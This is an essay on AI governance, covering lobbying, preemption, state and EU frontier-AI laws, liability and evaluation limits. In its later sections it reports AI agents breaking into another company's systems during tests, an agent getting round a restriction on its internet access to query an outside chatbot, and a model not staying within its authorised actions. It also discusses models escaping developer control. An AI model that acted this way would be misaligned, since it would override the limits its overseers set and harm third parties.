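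Suppose, for example, that a government taxes profits that owners withdraw from a company but not profits they reinvest, and that investments return 10% a year. If the tax rate stays at 20%, an owner with $100 of profit can withdraw it now and keep $80, or reinvest it, withdraw $110 next year and keep $88. If the rate stays at 50%, the owner can keep $50 now or $55 next year. Reinvesting earns 10% after tax at either rate, so the higher tax gives the owner no reason to invest less.

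Przeworski and Wallerstein did find that governments depend on investors before an expected policy takes effect. If the owner expects the tax to rise from 20% to 50% next year, he can take $80 now or $55 later, so reinvesting makes no sense. A policy that does no harm once in force can therefore still reduce investment while people wait for it.

AI investment is large enough for Lindblom's argument to matter. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from the year before, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. That equals a little over 2% of US economic output, although some of the money goes abroad and not all of it goes to AI. If a government's policies led these companies to halve their plans, it could expect to see the effect in its growth figures before the next election.

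The effect of a safety rule on investors depends on the rule. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock estimate that this would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months. No investor would cancel a data centre over that, but a licence that let officials stop a training run could deter investment because, as Barnett notes, investors have put up their money on the assumption that AI will keep improving. Przeworski and Wallerstein's result also suggests that several years of argument over a strict rule could deter more investment than the rule itself.

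If this is right, governments will accept low-cost disclosure rules but hesitate to do anything that could stop a frontier model. US states have behaved that way so far, with California and New York passing laws that consist mainly of transparency requirements. The suspension of Fable 5 is an exception, but officials saw a threat to national security, and the order affected one company for less than three weeks.

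### How an industry can capture its regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It can begin without bribery, when the regulator lacks expertise. Winter and Bullock write that private companies can pay AI specialists many times what a government can, and that both the United States and the European Union struggle to fill important posts. They add that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An agency without its own experts has to ask the companies what is dangerous and what is feasible, so it will tend to see the problem as they do.

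Hiring people from the industry gives governments the knowledge they lack, but it also gives the industry another way to capture them. The UK institute treats recruiting researchers from frontier laboratories as a measure of its success. The White House took on the venture capitalists David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan as AI advisers. Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, which has billions of dollars in AI start-ups. Officials who expect to return to the industry have a reason not to make enemies there, although moving into government does not show that an official favours a former employer. Banning these moves would leave the government with even less expertise.

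Lobbying has already affected chip controls, which are governments' strongest lever. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

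California's SB 1047 is the best-known state safety bill to fail after industry opposition. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to adopt safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic, after winning amendments, thought its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

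It is hard to tell how much lobbying explains the veto, because Newsom's objection had some merit. Winter and Bullock argue that the $100 million threshold would have been nearly obsolete within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying base model. But Winter and Bullock also think legislators probably added the threshold to reassure start-ups and others that the bill would affect only very large businesses, so the bill's opponents may have helped create the flaw. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law by the same senator.

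### Campaign money

In August 2025, investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, or committee that can spend unlimited sums on US elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its main donors include Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who want a single national approach to AI regulation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), the super PAC borrowed its method from the cryptocurrency industry, whose 2024 advertisements focused on whatever issues would win votes and didn't mention the industry. Meta also announced $65 million for state elections.

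Leading the Future's first major target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the state's AI safety law, who ran for Congress. The group spent $8 million against him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. But Public First, a rival group that wants stricter rules, spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Since the side with less money won, it is hard to attribute the result to spending alone. The campaign against Bores also drew such strong protests from OpenAI employees that Brockman dropped a second donation of $25 million.

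Over the whole election, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million. At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. That comparison overstates Leading the Future's success, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Some of its winners may also not act as its donors would like. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that the donors oppose.

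Public First's money also comes largely from an AI company. Its affiliate, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). A developer that funds a campaign for regulation can expect some influence over the rules. Still, the split in the industry weakens the usual account of capture, in which companies with a shared interest face an inattentive public.

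The threat of spending may matter more than the spending, since a legislator who fears a hostile campaign may never introduce a bill, and nobody can count the bills lost this way. NDTV Profit points out that the industry also has the easier task, which is to block legislation. A federal law must pass both houses of Congress and escape a presidential veto, so an opponent can stop it at any one of these stages.

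### Attempts to override state laws

Congress has been inactive, so most American AI law has come from the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The Trump administration, some members of Congress and much of the industry have tried to replace or block these laws, which is called preemption.

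| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, as part of a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | Republicans in Congress revive the idea | No law followed |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 creates a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denies some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones | States kept passing laws |
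| February 2026 | The White House opposes Utah's frontier AI bill | The bill died in the state senate |
| By May 2026 | Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sue over Colorado's AI law | Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled |
| June 2026 | A bipartisan draft in the House would preempt state laws for three years | 203 state legislators opposed the freeze |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposes a policy statement that federal rules can override state AI laws by implication | Still a proposal in late November |

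Formally, these attempts have achieved little. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that neither the executive order nor the FTC's proposal is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to preempt state laws. But pressure still worked in Colorado, where EPIC says the new law drops many important safety and testing requirements.

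White House pressure also worked for a while in Utah. A bill there would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and a House committee had approved it without dissent. Then the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable". The bill's author, Republican Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia plans to bring the bill back.

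Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that companies operating nationwide need consistent rules. Winter and Bullock agree that frontier AI should ultimately be a federal responsibility, but they call the burden of conflicting state rules on frontier development almost purely hypothetical. Their main objection is that if Congress abolished state rules before agreeing on federal ones, it might leave nothing in their place for years. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. They say no earlier Congress has preempted state regulation of a new technology before deciding how to regulate it nationally.

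### The White House Accord and what followed

Trump chose a voluntary agreement when he took up AI safety himself. On 29 September 2026, he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking during training and use. Each company also agreed to have an internal team check those controls, an outside auditor assess them, and a committee of its board oversee the process.

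No law requires a company to do any of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. It also reports that Trump called the agreement morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement sets no common auditor or test method, so a company could apparently choose a lenient auditor or method. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

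Outside audits could still find problems a company has missed, and the signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps" later. But the accord is weak evidence for the third premise. Trump had the industry's leaders in one room and got promises they could break without penalty. The same week, the Associated Press reported that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI and had said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

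Other parts of the government have been less accommodating. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC can demand documents and act against deceptive or unfair business practices, but it has no general authority to decide whether a model is safe.

On 4 October 2026 Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. Clayton said Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He is considering mandatory incident reports, partly because Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. He also wants to avoid holding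 developers back.

Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that a separate Justice Department task force, announced on 5 November, is meant to deal with foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The task force addresses misuse of American AI and would do little about a developer losing control of its own AI.

### The midterm elections and pressure for rules

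The elections of 3 November left Democrats with at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Earlier polls had suggested that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Opposition to data centres also has much to do with electricity bills, so a mandate to restrict data centres may not extend to preventing catastrophe.

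Several lawmakers have acted since then. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the largest developers that she introduced in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The new version would allow state laws that are stricter than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that it would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. Members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies.

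The new majority still cannot pass a safety law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. To override a Trump veto, Congress would need two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. The Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. A federal law therefore probably depends on Trump's consent until January 2029, unless public opinion moves many Republicans.

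States face fewer obstacles. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30. Connecticut had already passed a broad AI law in 2026, even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, asked the governor to veto it. State laws like this one are the clearest evidence that some governments will regulate AI despite pressure from companies and Washington.

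Some of the demand for rules comes from the industry itself. OpenAI called in September for mandatory national safety rules, and Anthropic drafted a bill. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement about the speed of frontier development. This support weakens Lindblom's argument, because a government has less reason to fear that a rule will drive away investment when the companies and their employees are asking for it. But a company that asks for national rules may also hope to escape stricter state ones, and OpenAI's president remains one of the largest donors to Leading the Future. The industry's support will be tested when Congress proposes a rule that would delay a profitable model.

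### Waiting for an accident

A serious accident might push governments to act on AI safety, but it might not produce a suitable law. Defenders of the third premise can argue that governments are slow only because AI has not yet killed many people, and that after a serious accident voters would demand action and few politicians would listen to lobbyists. The events of 2026 give this some support. Within months of OpenAI and Anthropic disclosing that agents under test had hacked into other companies' systems, the administration went from opposing new safety rules to considering mandatory incident reports. But those incidents produced no federal law. Even after a worse accident, governments could punish the company responsible or tighten rules against foreign hackers without addressing the underlying danger.

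The reply also assumes that a smaller accident will come before the catastrophe and leave time to respond. Barnett thinks nobody can be sure of that. A model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train may need only a few to run, and its files are easy to copy. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer cannot prove to other governments that every copy has been deleted. There is no agreed warning sign for when restraint becomes impossible, so Barnett recommends that governments act early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and requiring developers to report what their models can do.

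In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock start from the same uncertainty but are more worried about regulating too soon. They argue that governments should avoid strict rules now and build up the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Recruiting experts, arranging secure testing and writing flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that begins only after a disaster may do the work badly and harm the industry without protecting the public. They propose several preparations:

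- Developers would report safety information to the government in confidence, and independent auditors would check their claims.
- The law would protect employees who disclose serious dangers, even when their employer has broken no law.
- Congress would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, a wider role and more money.
- Agencies could pay more for technical staff and call on a reserve of private experts in an emergency.
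- Some rules would take effect only if a specified danger appeared, and regulators could update the definition of a frontier model without a new statute.

Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount of public money on this. They reason that AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so a measure with a 5% chance of helping would still be worth its cost. They give much more weight to costs to innovation, but expect those to be negligible.

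One objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them, or will use them against political enemies. Winter and Bullock take the second danger seriously, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an apparent abuse. They also point out that in a real emergency the government might need to cut off a company or force it to change a model, as the Pentagon did or threatened to do. They therefore leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals and focus on information and staff, which are harder to abuse.

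Their plan would make regulation after an accident faster and better informed. But it assumes that it will still be possible to act when the danger becomes clear, which Barnett disputes. It also depends on the political will that the third premise assumes. Hardly anyone publicly opposes more testing of AI models, yet Winter and Bullock report that Washington has treated bills to create a federal testing programme as having no serious chance of passing. Testing is among the cheapest safety measures available, so fear of losing investment cannot fully explain the bills' poor prospects.

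## Could the laws in force stop a dangerous model?

Several governments have passed safety laws despite these obstacles. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already apply to frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages from the same day. None of the three state laws lets an official stop a model because it is dangerous, but the EU can have a model taken off the European market.

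| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models in New York | Developers of frontier models | Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market |
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ FLOP for the strictest duties |
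| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report serious incidents within 15 days | As in California, but with 72 hours for incidents, plus registration | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure, report serious incidents |
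| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration, 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
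| Can an authority block training? | No | Not on safety grounds | Not on safety grounds | No |
| Can it block internal deployment? | No | Not on safety grounds | Not on safety grounds | No clear power |
| Can it block release? | No | Not on safety grounds | Not on safety grounds | Yes, within the EU |

### What the four laws require

The three state laws share most of their wording. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, finds their thresholds materially identical. Each law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack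 or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

California's SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework that explains how it manages such risks, and to follow it. The company decides which abilities count as dangerous and what to do about them. The law, reproduced in the AI law archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics for the framework but sets no minimum safety standard for any of them, so a company with a lax framework can comply fully.

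This approach has defenders. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and has government bodies check the results. They think California will still need stronger testing, fuller incident reports and a way to deal with AI systems that build their successors. If SB 53 is meant to inform the next law, its lack of a power to stop a model is less of a defect, provided the next law comes in time.

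All three state laws have a gap for companies with little revenue. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still publish basic facts about new models and report serious incidents, but the main penalties apply only to large developers. A well-funded laboratory with no products to sell could train a frontier model and face no fine for ignoring those duties.

New York and Illinois go a little further than California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the model's safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write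 further reporting rules, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. The state also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A May 2026 bill, the New York State Senate's *S10456*, would direct the new office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks.

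Illinois adds an annual audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must see all the material reasonably necessary for the job. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, so a company could pass with a dangerous model if its framework allowed that model. The company may also remove trade secrets and security details from the copy of the report that state officials receive.

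The EU sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP, and can designate smaller models case by case, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains. A developer above the threshold must test its model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These rules apply to American companies that offer their models in the EU, according to European Commission guidance. Unlike the state laws, the EU Act requires the developer to reduce the risk, so following its own weak policy isn't a complete defence.

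The four laws have had little time to produce an enforcement record. The Commission gained the power to fine model providers only in August 2026, and California's first public summary of incident reports isn't due until 1 January 2027. In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI denied breaking the law and argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and a company that writes its own rules can leave such ambiguity in them.

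### One dangerous model, from training to release

Suppose a Californian company with $5 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 5 × 10²⁶ operations and intends to sell it in the United States and Europe. The company doesn't know it yet, but the model will be able to guide a person with modest training through making a biological weapon.

SB 53 doesn't require a company to tell California when it begins training a model. The EU Act requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. The Commission therefore knows that a large model is coming, but nobody yet knows what it can do. Neither law lets the government forbid the training run.

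**The company tests the model and discovers the danger.** SB 53 doesn't require the company to report this within 15 days, because the discovery isn't a "critical safety incident" when nobody has been hurt. Even the theft of the model's weights would count as an incident only if it led to death or injury. The company applies its own framework, which may or may not require it to stop. An employee whose job is to assess such risks could warn the state attorney general, and the company could not lawfully retaliate. The attorney general could pass the warning to the federal government.

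In Europe, the Commission can request documents under *Article 91* of the AI Act and have independent experts test the model on its behalf. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the company might dispute how much it has to provide before release.

**Employees start using the model inside the company.** SB 53 doesn't count internal use as deployment, so the company doesn't have to publish a report. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If the company began using the model the day after it sent a summary, the office might not hear about the danger for almost three months. Even then, the office could not order the company to stop. The Commission's authority is also weak here, because its rules mainly cover models on the European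 market.

**The company releases the model.** SB 53 lets the company publish its report on the model when it releases it, so the public could learn of the danger and gain access to the model on the same day. If the release broke the company's own framework, the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation, and might also ask a court for an order under California's general law against unlawful business practices. But if the framework allowed the release and the company described the risk honestly, it would have complied with SB 53.

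The European Commission has more power at this stage. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets it request that a company reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that EU product safety rules give the company some procedural rights first. A withdrawal would stop sales of the model in the EU, but the company could keep selling it elsewhere, and a biological weapon made elsewhere could still reach Europe. If the company had published the model's weights, a recall could not retrieve the copies.

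### What the fines can deter

Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. At that rate, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 equals about eight minutes of revenue, and the maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois equals about 24 minutes. The maximum EU fine would be $1.95 billion, or about 11 days of revenue, if the whole $65 billion counted as turnover. But the EU uses turnover from the previous financial year, which is much lower for a company growing this fast.

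Whether a fine deters a company depends on how much the company would gain by breaking the rule. Suppose a month's delay for extra safety work would cost it $500 million in profit. Under SB 53, the company would gain by skipping the work even if it were certain to be fined for 100 violations, because those fines would total at most $100 million. A fine of $1.95 billion would outweigh the $500 million if the company thought its chance of paying the fine was above about 26%.

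Companies have other reasons to obey. A lawsuit by the state attorney general could frighten customers and investors and draw attention from federal agencies. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and shareholders could separately sue a listed company that made one. These costs could easily exceed the fine. They give the company a strong reason to tell the truth and keep its promises, but a weaker reason to promise anything demanding.

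### Damage too large to pay for

The state laws leave ordinary lawsuits for damages in place, and these could deter companies more than fines do because the amount owed grows with the harm. A large developer could probably pay for an accident just over the laws' threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it a good reason to prevent such an accident.

The incentive weakens once the damage exceeds what the company owns. The economist Steven Shavell described this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose no more than $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million. A $200 million safety measure that eliminated the risk would be well worth the cost to society, but it would lose money for the company's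 shareholders.

Shared industry liability would make other developers pay when one cannot. American nuclear law already works partly this way. Every reactor operator contributes when the damages from an accident exceed the responsible operator's insurance. In the AI example, a pool of five companies worth $100 billion each would raise the industry's expected loss to $50 million, which is still less than the safety measure costs. Each company would also have a reason to watch the others and report recklessness, but careful companies would object to paying for careless ones.

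Compulsory insurance has a different advantage because it makes the company pay before anything goes wrong. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Cristian Trout (2024) proposes that frontier developers be strictly liable for catastrophic accidents up to a limit and be required to insure against them. He expects insurers to study the risk, monitor their customers and press for stricter rules, as they have done in nuclear power. A company that adopted the $200 million safety measure could then recover some of the cost through lower premiums.

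But private insurers could not cover the whole $10 trillion. Brokers estimate that all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, together have well under $1 trillion in capital. Trout's second paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), suggests that the government cover the uninsurable part and charge developers a fee based on their risk. If the fee matched the full expected damage of $1 billion, the company would gain $800 million by adopting the safety measure. The fee would be hard to set because nobody has data on AI catastrophes. Trout proposes surveying experts, including the developers, and rewarding honest answers.

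Gabriel Weil's proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) doesn't depend on insurance. He argues that courts should award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that the company pays for the risk of catastrophe while the company can still afford to. This works only if a smaller accident comes first. Nobody could sue after human extinction, so liability can reduce that risk only by charging companies beforehand or by making them more careful about lesser harms.

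In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles model how liability and testing work together. They assume that developers profit from an algorithm that may harm other people, and that the size of the harm is very uncertain. A regulator can refuse to approve an algorithm, require tests, or make developers liable for the harm. In their model, neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing is enough to achieve the best outcome for society. Combining testing with liability comes close if testing is cheap, even when a developer cannot pay for all the damage.

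A simple example, separate from their mathematics, helps explain the result. Suppose a model would earn its developer $10 billion and has a 10% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and the developer could pay at most $50 billion.

- **With liability alone**, the developer expects to pay $5 billion, which is less than its profit, so it releases the model. The expected damage to society is $50 billion.
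- **With a perfect test alone**, the developer learns whether the model is harmful but has no financial reason to hold it back.
- **With both**, a bad result means that the developer expects to pay the full $50 billion. It therefore keeps the model off the market, even though it could cover only a tenth of the damage.

Suppose the test detects only half of all harmful models. A model that passes still has about a 5% chance of causing disaster. The developer expects to pay about $2.6 billion and releases it, even though the expected damage is about $26 billion. The case for combining testing and liability therefore relies heavily on accurate tests, and "Can a regulator tell whether a model is dangerous?" examines how accurate they are. The economic model also puts a finite price on harm, which makes it more useful for ordinary accidents than for extinction.

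### What stronger laws would add

Licensing would make a company wait for official approval, whereas under SB 53 it can release a model unless somebody finds a legal way to stop it. A licence for release would have stopped the imaginary model from going on sale if officials had recognised the danger, but employees could still have used it inside the company. To cover that use, the government would have to require approval for internal use or for training. Officials would then have many more decisions to make, often before anyone could test the finished model.

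The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025 by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, comes close to licensing. It would require developers of advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. A developer that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. That minimum is still only eight minutes of each day's revenue, so even this bill would depend on companies' willingness to obey the law, or on a court order.

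The FRONTIER Act, in its original form, would create a federal version of the state laws with more supervision. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a Commerce Department official who would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, which the state laws lack. The largest developers would also have to hire independent verifiers to assess their safety work continuously. The government would license the verifiers but not the models. If the imaginary company's framework had allowed it to sell a model that could help make biological weapons, the new official could have required a stricter framework.

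Anthropic's draft bill would give the government an explicit power to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the government could block a model's release or use only under these conditions:

1. The model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
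2. The risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
3. The Commerce Department asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model, and the judge agrees.

No other federal agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would review developers regularly and would have to report any imminent risk of these kinds to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding it. The framework behind the bill covers developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or they spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would close much of the gap that the state laws leave for laboratories with nothing to sell.

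Under this bill, the imaginary model could have been stopped before it went on sale. An evaluator could have reported it within three days. The bill covers use as well as release, so a judge might also have halted internal deployment. But the government would have had to show that the risk was near-term. The company could have replied that an attacker would need a year to obtain materials and learn the laboratory work, and a judge without technical training would have had to decide between rival experts.

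The draft would also protect developers from the government. In the Fable 5 suspension, officials took Anthropic's models offline with a letter. Under the draft, they would first have to persuade a judge. That would make abuse harder, which matters after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. It would also slow the government in a real emergency, although federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day. Anthropic has an interest in narrow conditions, and Congress may want broader ones.

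### What delayed models in 2026

The Fable 5 suspension, the government's most dramatic intervention of 2026, relied on export law. None of the four laws required the suspension. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a government review of new frontier models, but Latham & Watkins describes the review as voluntary.

OpenAI voluntarily delayed more work. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, a large group of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

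On 20 September an agent in another training run got around a restriction on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause in all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only once it was confident it had added enough safeguards. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

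These pauses are good evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety. They also covered training and internal use, which the four laws can do little or nothing to stop. A defender of the dependence argument could add that companies act partly because they fear what governments will do otherwise. That is plausible for OpenAI, which faced a Senate investigation and was calling for national rules that month. SB 53 may also have helped, since OpenAI would have risked a lawsuit by ignoring its own published framework.

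SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the July attack. The attack caused no known death or injury, and damage below $1 billion doesn't meet the law's definition of catastrophe. That leaves the category for models that deceive their developer to escape its controls. It applies only if the deception occurred outside a test designed to produce it and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so lawyers could argue about whether the attack qualified.

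A company that pauses voluntarily can restart whenever it chooses. OpenAI decided for itself when the danger was serious enough to stop and what safeguards would be enough to continue, and a competitor with a similar model had no duty to wait. Companies can also weaken their policies. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

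## Can a regulator tell whether a model is dangerous?

An official with the power to stop a dangerous model would still have to know which models are dangerous. The fourth premise of the dependence argument assumes that officials can tell and that engineers know how to make a model safe. If officials can't check, a company could satisfy the law on paper while selling a dangerous model.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, but according to Just Security, neither the Act nor its accompanying guidance specifies how much reduction is enough or how to measure it.

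### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Testers give the model tasks, such as finding flaws in a program, and count how many it completes. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

When a model completes a task, testers know it can do at least that much and perhaps more. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound. A failure is much weaker evidence, since the testers may have given the model poor tools or instructions, and a regulator who relies on it could underestimate the model. On one hacking test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed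 several.

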